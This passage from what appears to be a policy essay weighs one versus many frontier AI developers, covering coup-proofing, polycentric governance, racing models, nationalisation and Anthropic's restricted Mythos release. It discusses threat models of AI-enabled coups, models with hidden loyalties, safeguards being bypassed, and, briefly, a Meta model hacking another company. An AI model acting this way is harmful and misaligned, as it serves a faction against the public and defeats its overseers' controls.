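These studies are observational, and rulers do not create new forces at random. A ruler who expects a coup has more reason to set up a presidential guard, so part of the rise in attempts may come from danger that already existed. The same bias could hide a deterrent effect if rulers with counterweights would otherwise have faced the most attempts. The finding on success is less affected by this bias because it compares the outcomes of attempts already under way, though rulers with several forces may differ from others in ways that also help them survive.

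De Bruin's data weaken one argument for having many AI developers. Forethought's researchers expected fewer people to try to seize power if rivals made it harder, but in De Bruin's data plotters faced worse odds and tried just as often. Resentment may explain this. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), which presents the book's argument, describes how counterbalancing can anger the regular army and provoke new attempts. AI companies already have competitors, so one more would probably cause less anger than a new palace guard causes among generals. A government that set up its own laboratory, or took military work away from the leading supplier, might cause more anger.

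Developers also differ from armed forces in that they cannot physically stop anyone unless weapons or infrastructure run on their models, whereas a presidential guard can shoot at mutinous troops. The closest parallel would be an army that bought AI from several suppliers and instructed each supplier's systems to resist a coup by the others. That army would also risk escalation, since a failed coup could leave two sets of autonomous weapons fighting each other.

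Counterbalancing also differs in that it protects the ruler. The guard and the army both answer to the head of state, and De Bruin's studies measure how well the guard keeps that person in office. The studies are therefore evidence that a second supplier could help stop a company or a group of officers from overthrowing a government. They give little reason to think it would stop a president who abused power, because the president would command both forces.

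Timing may matter too. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators manage to split their forces despite the risk that the army will retaliate, and builds on findings that timing is essential to the success of such measures. By analogy, a government would find it easier to bring in a second AI supplier before the first became indispensable to its armed forces.

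### Many centres under shared rules

Coup-proofing relies on organisations that might fight each other, whereas polycentric governance was a response to the more ordinary problem of how to govern a metropolitan area. American reformers of the 1950s saw the cities, counties and special districts of such an area as "organized chaos" and wanted to merge them. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that many independent governments could work well together. They treated whether this happens as a question for evidence, whose answer depends on how the units compete, what contracts they make and how they settle conflicts. Vincent Ostrom later added that the units adjust to one another within a general system of rules.

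A polycentric system also differs from a merely decentralised one, in which a central authority has handed out some of its power and can take it back. If companies could develop frontier AI only under a licence that the president could revoke at will, the system would be merely decentralised, however many companies there were.

Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren thought that competition worked best where buyers could compare suppliers and where the effects of a service stayed within one area. Their main example was the Lakewood Plan in Los Angeles County. From 1954, newly incorporated cities bought services from the county, from neighbouring cities or from private firms. The county sold police protection in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, with supporting services, at a fixed price. A city knew what it was buying and could choose another supplier. They warned that suppliers may compete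 through side-payments where nobody can measure the value of a service. Buyers of AI can compare prices and test scores, but they cannot easily tell which of two models has a hidden loyalty. Developers could compete on that kind of safety only if a trusted evaluator measured it.

One centre of power can absorb others by controlling a resource they need. Los Angeles built southern California's first major aqueduct on its own and required neighbouring communities to merge with the city if they wanted the water. Opposition to this blocked further projects on the same terms. The cities then negotiated through a neutral association and formed a joint water district, which built the Colorado River aqueduct. A developer far ahead of its rivals could use access to its best models much as Los Angeles used water, and its rivals would have less time to organise if its lead was growing.

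Elinor Ostrom tested these ideas over several decades. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments and found no case in which a large centralised force did better than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. Metropolitan areas were more efficient when many departments provided patrols and other direct services but only a few provided radio communications and crime laboratories. AI might similarly benefit from several developers and a few well-equipped evaluators, although the police studies measured efficiency rather than resistance to a seizure of power.

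### Whether many centres can provide safety

The classic objection to polycentric governance is that independent centres will not provide goods that everyone shares. A developer that delays a model for more safety tests bears the whole cost of the delay, while its competitors and the public get much of the benefit. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren conceded that no town has much incentive to bear the full cost of controlling pollution that affects a whole region, and that each can excuse its inaction by pointing to its neighbours. They thought the problem especially serious in a polycentric system and accepted that some authority may need to impose sanctions when costs and benefits fall unevenly.

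They replied that independence does not rule out common institutions. Californian water suppliers that drew on the same underground basins took their disputes to the state courts, which settled particular cases without taking over the suppliers. Towns created special districts to control air pollution. Local governments also had a reason to agree among themselves, because a settlement imposed from above would reduce their autonomy. They could veto any proposal they disliked, which made negotiation slow but left them more choice than a central decision would. But officials who wanted to avoid open conflict tended to suppress information about their disagreements.

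Vincent Ostrom made a more fundamental reply in *The Eclipse of Federalism*. Woodrow Wilson, a political scientist before he became president, had argued that dividing authority makes it less responsible. Ostrom countered with Thomas Hobbes's analysis of the sovereign, who makes the law and is therefore above it. If Hobbes was right, nobody can hold to account a single authority strong enough to guarantee a shared good. Applied to AI, this means that a central body might stop developers from racing, but in a way that creates the conditions for capture.

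Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, irrigation systems and other shared resources, and found many cases in which users had made their own rules, watched one another and punished offenders. Economists had predicted that users would ruin such resources unless a government took control or somebody owned them privately. In laboratory experiments, people who could not communicate took too much from a shared resource, and letting them talk reduced the overuse. Ostrom drew eight design principles from the arrangements that lasted. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies them to AI governance as ways of bringing individual and group interests closer together. They include clear boundaries, a say in the rules for those affected, accountable monitors, penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence, and layers of organisation for larger systems.

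AI developers meet some of these conditions because they are few, know one another and deal with each other repeatedly. But the public, which would suffer from an accident or a coup, is not a party to agreements among companies. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren described the same defect in a city that discharges its sewage downstream, where the people affected have no vote. Communication among developers helps them agree on caution, but it also removes some of the distrust that Madison hoped would keep conspirators apart. Published agreements and outside observers would reduce the risk of conspiracy.

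*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares Ostrom's principles with existing ways of governing AI as a shared resource. It finds that graduated sanctions, or penalties that are not all-or-nothing, are the least developed of the principles, and puts designing such penalties first on its agenda. It also recommends nested organisations, in which each outer layer supplies the functions the layer inside it lacks. For frontier AI, courts or regulators could be the outer layer, with powers to fine a developer, restrict its access to computing power and finally suspend its work.

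Graduated penalties also assume that the group will survive the first offence. A fishing village can start with a small fine because one large catch does not destroy the stock. Developers and regulators could treat late disclosure or a skipped test the same way. But if an attempt at capture succeeds, the people who would impose the next penalty may have lost the power to do so. Rules against capture would have to stop an attempt early, through inspections and vetoes over the use of models.

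## The case for one project or a few

People who want one frontier project, or very few, argue from safety or from accountability. The safety argument is that a single developer's mistake could cause a catastrophe, so each extra developer adds risk, and competition makes all of them less careful. The accountability argument is that the owners of AI companies are themselves a faction, so dividing development among them would protect nobody else, and the public should own the technology. These arguments can lead to different institutions, since a safety advocate might accept a tightly controlled private monopoly, while an advocate of public ownership might accept several state-owned developers.

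### The most optimistic developer decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Each member judges independently, and with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. A harmful step goes ahead if one member overestimates its value enough. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic judgement, and the larger the group, the further that judgement is likely to be from the truth.

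If each of n AI developers independently has a probability p of wrongly releasing a catastrophic model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 2%, for example, the overall risk would be 9.6% with five developers and 33% with twenty. By the same arithmetic, five rivals are more likely than one to expose a fraud.

In one of the paper's examples, the harm from an action is as large as the typical error in judging it, so each member has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. With four members, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. Everyone in the example wants the common good and is as likely to overestimate the harm as to underestimate it, so better-motivated chief executives would not remove the problem.

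Bostrom and colleagues give historical cases in which one actor was enough to cause an outcome that others could have caused but didn't. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret until the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it. The closest parallel in AI is the release of a model's weights, because if one developer publishes, everyone else's restraint is no longer effective.

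*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the unilateralist's curse to AI development and warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could have trained a frontier model, so the curse applies to far fewer than 72 actors.

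If five developers each carry an independent 2% risk, their combined risk is 9.6%, so a single project would be safer than the five together even if it were four times as dangerous as any one of them. A single project could also pause more easily, because a pause that needs every developer's consent fails if one refuses. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, in which any member can block a step, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can.

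Two things narrow this margin. As with exposing a fraud, the formula overstates the effect of adding developers if they share methods and staff and so tend to make the same mistakes. The risk also depends more on the number of decisions than on the number of organisations. A single project that trained five models in turn, each with a 2% risk, would run the same 9.6% risk as five developers training one model each.

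A national project would also leave foreign developers in place. Of the seven developers near the front in 2026, five were American and two Chinese. If each project carried a 2% risk, merging the American five would cut the total risk from 13.2% to 5.9%. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse reappears among nations when people defer to national laws, because the most permissive country decides.

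There are remedies other than a merger. The paper proposes that members of such a group act less readily than their own judgement suggests. They could pool their information, demand stronger evidence before acting, or defer to a group decision. In its simulations, letting one arbitrary member decide for everyone removes most of the harm, but a majority vote does better because it also averages out individual errors. A single project resembles the arbitrary member, since everyone has to live with its director's mistakes. American microbiologists acted collectively in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference the following February and didn't require merging any laboratories.

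Bostrom and colleagues also concede that a rule against unilateral action might have done more harm than good in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that unilateral action has usually helped. Bostrom's group replies that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse. In AI, whether unilateral action helps probably depends on the act, since published model weights cannot be recalled the way a mistaken leak about a company's conduct can be corrected.

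### Urns and bad draws

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. If anyone could make one, it would be disastrous for even one person in a million to want to destroy a city.

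The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the most widely condemned crimes.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems where vital national interests are at stake.
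- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's example of DNA synthesis supports having few developers. A small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so customers would not need their own synthesis machines. A few AI developers that sold access to their models but kept the weights could likewise refuse dangerous requests. Bostrom expects that some dangerous technologies will at first need rare skills or equipment, which would give society a few years to prepare. With AI the delay could be far shorter, since the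 best open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier.

But if the hypothesis is true, a single national project would fall far short of what is needed. Bostrom concludes that a general solution would need effective global governance and extremely effective preventive policing, and sketches a world in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. He explicitly leaves the drawbacks of these remedies for others to weigh. Those drawbacks are central to the worry about capture, because a faction that controlled such a surveillance system could use it to find its opponents.

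Critics of Forethought's paper on a single Western project use the urn analogy differently. In their version, each ball is an AI system, some of the systems are misaligned, and every developer that builds one draws another ball. They think destruction is easier than defence, so one misaligned system could do more harm than an aligned system built a few months earlier could prevent. They therefore argue that the world should draw as few balls as possible and use any aligned system to improve the odds before drawing again. This argument applies even when developers are not racing and, unlike the unilateralist's curse, does not require anyone to misjudge the risk.

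Supporters of having several developers reply that one responsible developer might be enough to protect everyone. It could discover how to align advanced AI, or produce experiments that convinced the others of the danger. Five developers, two of which had solved alignment, might be safer than a single project with a 40% chance of solving it. Critics doubt that a company would give its rivals such a valuable secret. They also expect that evidence of danger would matter mainly if a government then restricted the other developers. The two sides disagree largely about whether defenders with aligned AI could contain an attacker. Even a supporter of several developers might change sides once AI could design weapons capable of ending civilisation.

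### The weakest holder

The critics make a similar argument about theft. If several developers have models of about the same capability, a thief needs to break into only the least secure one. More organisations also mean more employees who might leak information or spy. In one critic's hypothetical example, an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three developers, the attacker has to divide its effort, so its chance against each falls to 33%, but its chance of succeeding at least once is about 70%. To match the single project's security, each of the three would have to keep the chance below about 21%.

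A theft from a developer far behind the leader would matter less. But the case for distributing development depends on rivals being able to check the leader with comparable models, so its defenders cannot also argue that a theft from those rivals would matter little.

### A model of racing

The arguments from the curse and the urn hold even if each developer remains just as cautious when others enter. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how competition might reduce that caution. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, capability affects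 a team's chance of winning much more than reducing safety does.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The calculation is easiest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous if it did, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More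 teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader reduces its safety level, s, only until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. This happens when s equals the lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. Extra teams narrow the average gap between the top two, so the risk again rises.

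The result can reverse when teams know only their own capability. Weaker teams then cut more corners on safety, and a dangerous AI wins only if all the teams are weak, which is less likely when there are more of them. Adding teams therefore lowers the risk if skill matters enough. The table applies the paper's formulas with enmity set to 0.5.

| What each team knows | Corner-cutting matters a lot (µ = 1): two teams | Five teams | Skill matters more (µ = 5): two teams | Five teams |
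|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams in their model were safest when they knew nothing about anyone's capability. They recommended reducing enmity by building trust or agreeing on common aims, and thought merging teams would help in most situations. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise to share very large profits, which could lower enmity because a losing team would still receive something. Real developers fall between the model's cases, because public tests reveal a good deal about released models but developers can hide unreleased ones.

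The model supports a single project less than it seems to, because its finding of zero risk from one team follows from its assumptions. In the model, a lone team has no competitors, so it chooses full safety, and full safety always prevents disaster. A real project might rush to please a president, save money on testing, or take every known precaution and still be wrong about what was needed.

The model also has only one race and one winner, so no rival can contain a dangerous AI after it appears. It has no regulator, and it assumes that safety only slows a team down. Participants in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, suggested adding a government regulator and argued that an AI may need some kinds of safety to work well at all. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, supports the idea that a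 team's position in the race affects its caution. But the most important omission here is how the winner uses its power. The model treats a successful AI the same whether its owner cures diseases or overthrows a government, so it cannot compare the danger of racing with the danger of capture.

### The owners as the faction

Advocates of public ownership start with the people who control AI companies now. Cohen (2025), in the *Fordham Law Review*, describes the leading technology owners as oligarchs who are reshaping finance and public administration to suit themselves. Cohen says they also hope to decide humanity's future by themselves, partly by pursuing artificial general intelligence. If this is right, five companies run by people with similar interests are a poor check on one another, even if they compete for customers.

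In an October 2026 column, Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and asks why a few owners should control it. Part of Ackerman's evidence is that companies kept building AI even though people in the industry saw the danger. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman also attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, under which regulators would block models that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Ackerman treats these thresholds as the amount of harm Anthropic thinks acceptable. A threshold for blocking a product does not make the harm below it lawful, but Anthropic's support for the bill shows a developer helping to decide how much risk the public should bear.

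In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the owners should get no compensation. Ackerman was replying to readers who thought the proposal was to buy the owners out, as France did at great expense when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. Ackerman regards ownership as a question of sovereignty, of whether the people or a few rich men rule. Competition among the owners does not put the people in charge, because voters cannot remove any of them.

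*How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, a November 2025 essay in Ackerman's newsletter Forever Wars, describes a possible legal route to government control of AI companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to give priority to national-security needs. If AI companies ran out of money and asked for help, the government could set prices just short of confiscatory levels or put the companies into receivership. The essay would justify these measures with the owners' own claim to Washington that national security depends on AI.

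The law limits a president's power to seize companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the steel industry, and in 1953 Congress let the power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act lapse. *Forever Wars* proposes that Congress restore that power, and suggests that appointing new justices, or threatening to, might overcome the precedent. This would weaken two checks on the president to remove the owners of AI companies. It would also leave the new powers to every later president, including one who wanted to capture AI. The Defense Department had threatened to use the act against Anthropic by early 2026, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

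Ackerman answers that only the state is strong enough to confront the owners, and that democratic politics can control the state. Public ownership has an advantage over private monopoly because voters can remove a president. That advantage would disappear if obedient AI replaced the officials who carry out election results.

Public ownership also does not require a single project. A government could own several developers and keep them separate, or own part of each. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, and Donald Trump announced on 10 June 2026 that his administration was exploring stakes in them, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Don’t Put the Government on the Cap Table*. *National Security Case for AI* (2024), a Vanderbilt University paper, favours public ownership and operation of parts of the AI industry, such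 as cloud infrastructure. It rejects the claim that regulating the leading companies would let China win.

Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* comes closest to combining the accountability and safety arguments. In its scenario, the two companies would be publicly owned and serve democratic values instead of profit. Scientific cooperation would replace rival training runs, and the government would limit training resources according to the public benefit. This might reduce racing between the two companies, though other developers could still race against them.

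### Thierer's reply

In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer opposed both outright nationalisation and milder forms such as equity stakes. He argues that markets show which ideas work by letting many firms try and fail, whereas officials would have to choose the winners in advance. In his view, companies would then compete for political favour, and the United States would lose the dynamism that put it ahead of other countries. Some safety advocates would welcome slower AI development under a state monopoly, provided that foreign developers did not take the lead.

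Thierer's evidence of political pressure is more relevant to capture. After the Trump administration obtained a special stake in U.S. Steel, it used the stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, a modest example of officials using even a partial stake for political ends. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, Brendan Carr, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and comedians' remarks about Trump. A government with similar influence over AI companies could press them to change their models' answers.

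The broadcasting example, however, weakens Thierer's own alternative of general taxes and regulation instead of government ownership. Carr needed only a regulator's powers to threaten the broadcasters, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, another of Thierer's examples, protected established airlines for decades without owning them. Private ownership alone therefore does not keep developers independent of the government. Thierer also has little to say to Cohen or Ackerman about owners who already have too much power, beyond trusting competition to restrain them.

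### Regulation, China and the cost of an attack

Forethought's researchers accept that a single project would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but they expect the gain to be small if regulation works. Rules could stop any company from gaining an advantage by skipping tests, and could require a central body's approval for any attempt to train a much more capable model. Teams inside a single project might also race one another. Critics reply that giving a body the power to decide who trains what, and when, is also a form of centralisation. This arrangement would still differ from a single project, because the approving body would not own the models and several companies would still know how to build them.

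Regulation might not work. The researchers admit that good rules are hard to write for such a new field, and that a single project might be the only practical way to stop dangerous racing. But regulation and a single project both depend on a competent government. An administration that could not regulate five companies well might also run one project badly, and there would be no domestic competitor to replace it.

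Competition can also reward safety. Developers have reasons to examine rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference. A business will notice if a model deletes its files, but buyers would struggle to detect dangerous goals, such as hidden loyalties, without a trusted evaluator. Competition is therefore more likely to improve everyday reliability than to prevent a rare catastrophe, which would mostly harm people who had never bought the product.

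China could cancel some of the benefit of merging the American developers. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the American lead and give the project time to pause near the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own resources in response, or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the project. And if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to stop, even with a long lead. In the earlier illustration, with five American and two Chinese developers, the risk from each Chinese developer would have to rise from 2% to about 5.9% to cancel the whole benefit of the merger. That is a large increase, but nobody knows how strongly a rival government would react.

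Forethought's researchers agree that, other things being equal, one project would be easier to defend against theft. It would have more money and fewer security systems to protect, and it could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign intelligence services might attack it earlier and with more resources. Its size could also give them new openings, since a very large project might have more staff and buildings than several smaller ones combined. The critics' calculation accounts for an attacker having to divide its effort among several projects, but not for any increase in total effort that a single project would provoke.

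The researchers think the American government could protect several developers, either by supplying security or by requiring companies to meet a high standard before they could sell their models. The prospect of huge profits would give companies a strong reason to comply. The researchers acknowledge that they are not security experts, and the critics doubt that several companies would be as secure as one government project. Even if the critics are right, the benefit of the extra security would depend on who was trying to steal the weights. Better defences would probably limit proliferation by stopping criminals and poorer states, but China would have the skill and a stronger motive to keep trying.

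## The case for sharing access and binding developers

Advocates of a single project and advocates of many developers both focus on getting the number of developers right. Others think the number matters less than who can use the best models and what those models refuse to do. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) considers keeping several companies level with one another but prefers other remedies, because a closer race would leave each company less time to make its models safe and a tie would be hard to engineer. Cotra also expects that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI greatly speeds up AI research, so something other than rivals may have to limit the leader's power.

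Cotra proposes two rules. A company would have to offer for sale any model it uses internally. It would also have to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them differently. Both rules need a third party to verify compliance, and Cotra does not say who that should be.

### Selling what a company uses itself

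The first rule addresses exclusive access. If a company's engineers started using a new model in March, its customers, its rivals and the government could buy access to it that month. The company would still hold the weights and have a head start on the next model, but it could no longer do research or plan strategy with a tool that nobody else had.

A company could comply with this rule and still defeat its purpose by charging more than almost anyone could pay, or by selling a weaker version under the same name. According to Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Anthropic adopted a policy in 2026 that could silently degrade a product's answers when a customer seemed to be training a competing system. It reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. A verifier would therefore need to see records of which models a company's own staff run and compare those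 models' answers with the ones customers get.

Some models may also be too dangerous to sell. Under Cotra's rule, a company with such a model would have to sell it anyway or stop its own staff from using it, even to prepare defences. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups instead proposes deciding access one capability at a time.

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Strategy and general intellectual work | Usually the public; if that is too risky, the developer's staff and board, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
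| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors |
| Hacking | At first, only people who secure critical systems |
| Weapons development | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing the work |

The researchers advise most firmly against making any dangerous capability available to only one party. They say early use of hacking tools should require several parties to monitor the defenders, so that nobody secretly exploits a flaw instead of fixing it. It should also require that the defenders inside an AI company not include executives or anyone else well placed to plant a hidden loyalty.

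The researchers want developers to tell legislators from every major party what their models can do, who is using them and with how much computing power. Journalists and academics would get as much of this information as security allows, and independent auditors would confirm that it was accurate and that any redactions were justified. Courts would help oversee a single project, and judges might be able to veto some orders to military AI. Legislators would also get access to the models themselves, so a committee could look for abuses in an emergency decree as quickly as a president's AI could draft it.

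The researchers want the government to buy military AI from several independent developers. Contracts would let both sides veto especially dangerous uses, and no one person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. One advantage of contracts over a government's internal rules is that the government cannot rewrite a contract alone.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 shows how hard it is to share a dangerous capability without creating exclusive access. The model could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them, mostly without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for strong security.

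Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. On 7 April it named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which would use Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software, and promised up to $100 million in free use. This was close to Forethought's advice to give defenders access first, but Anthropic alone chose the defenders.

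Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks, that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. According to the card, widespread internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. By April the company therefore knew of thousands of ways to break into other people's computers that hardly anyone else knew about. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic could in theory have used them.

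There is no sign that Anthropic did, and it took a step that outsiders can partly check. For many flaws that still needed fixing, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the secret details. Once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can confirm that they match the hash. A match proves that Anthropic knew of the flaw in April, but not that it listed every flaw it knew.

Many organisations with a good claim to the model did not get it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American banks and power plants, had no access two weeks after the launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The National Security Agency, which spies abroad and secures government systems, did have access, although its parent department had declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Axios could not establish why CISA was left out. Anthropic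 had briefed CISA on the model, and the Trump administration had been shrinking the agency, which had lost over a third of its staff.

Banks were divided in the same way. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026) reported that several American banks had access while the rest of the industry tried to catch up. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, argued that all relevant institutions should have the model, to avoid distorting competition (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). The Next Web reported that his bank then urged the European Union to demand access, because European banks could not otherwise test their systems against an attacker who had Mythos.

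The White House objected when Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120 organisations, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Security was one reason, but officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more companies without hindering the government's own use, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that computing power was not a constraint (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). If the officials' worry was real, the executive had an interest in keeping other users out to protect its own use.

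The restrictions may not have kept out all unauthorized users. In late April, Anthropic was investigating a report that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos.

By June the company and the government had settled on a larger group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, which brought the total to around 200. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced security tools, so at best about one in a thousand of them had access. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so competition would end the exclusive access even if Anthropic did nothing. If Anthropic had been the only frontier project, the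 exclusive access would have lasted until Anthropic or the government decided to end it.

Mythos was a general-purpose model, so withholding it because of its hacking skills also withheld everything else it could do. Anthropic has since sold models with safeguards that block most hacking requests, and it relaxes those safeguards for people it has vetted. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. This is a workable compromise between Cotra's rule and secrecy, but it relies on safeguards that people may get around. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company switched off two newer models for every customer on 12 June after the government barred all foreign nationals from using them, apparently because it feared such a bypass. A rule requiring companies to sell their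 models would also have to bind the executive branch.

Under a literal reading of Cotra's rule, Mythos would have gone on sale in February, before anyone had fixed the flaws. A better version might allow a delay with a fixed end date and have someone other than the developer choose the early users. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind.

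### Access for everyone

Several technology leaders went further in mid-2026 and argued for giving powerful AI to as many people as possible. In Meta's August essay, Mark Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario, if the aim is to keep AI itself in check, is that leading developers train powerful models and keep them to themselves. He thinks a court would be unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than courts are today if everyone had one.

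The comparison holds only if everyone's lawyer is equally good. But a model does better work when it has more computing power, so a company that could run a thousand copies would still have an advantage over a person who could afford one. Zuckerberg relies on this himself when he argues that the police and the army, with more computing power, will stay ahead of criminals who use the same models. Broad access therefore prevents a monopoly on a model but does not make its users equally powerful.

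He also proposes that developers give the government partly trained versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can secure critical systems before public release. He accepts that the government might need a period of advantage, which would strengthen defences but also give the executive exclusive access for a while.

Meta would gain from the policies Zuckerberg recommends. If, as he says, most other developers build AI for companies and governments, a victory for individuals would be a victory for Meta. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction people have with the service, although it recently added an incognito mode. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.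 These interests are a reason to ask Meta for commitments it could not easily withdraw, though they do not make his argument wrong. One such commitment is publishing weights, which Meta said it would do for two models.

The open-weights letter that Jensen Huang promoted, and that Microsoft signed, argues that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. The signers also want the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips people need to run downloaded models. None of the first 25 signers sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, so they had little to lose if free models drove prices down. OpenAI, which does sell closed models, signed later.

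Anthropic used Mythos to find flaws that people had missed for decades, which supports part of the defensive argument. But Anthropic reported in June that checking, disclosing and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. While that remains true, giving attackers and defenders the same model at the same time favours the attackers.

In the essay that criticised Anthropic, Andy Konwinski rejects unconditional openness and asks for a public research commons. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for enough computing power to let independent scientists work at the frontier without joining a private developer. Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which build products on AI models and would benefit from a larger supply of them. He concedes that a commons could not match the budgets of the largest developers. It would probably be better at training people to judge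 frontier models than at building a model strong enough to resist one.

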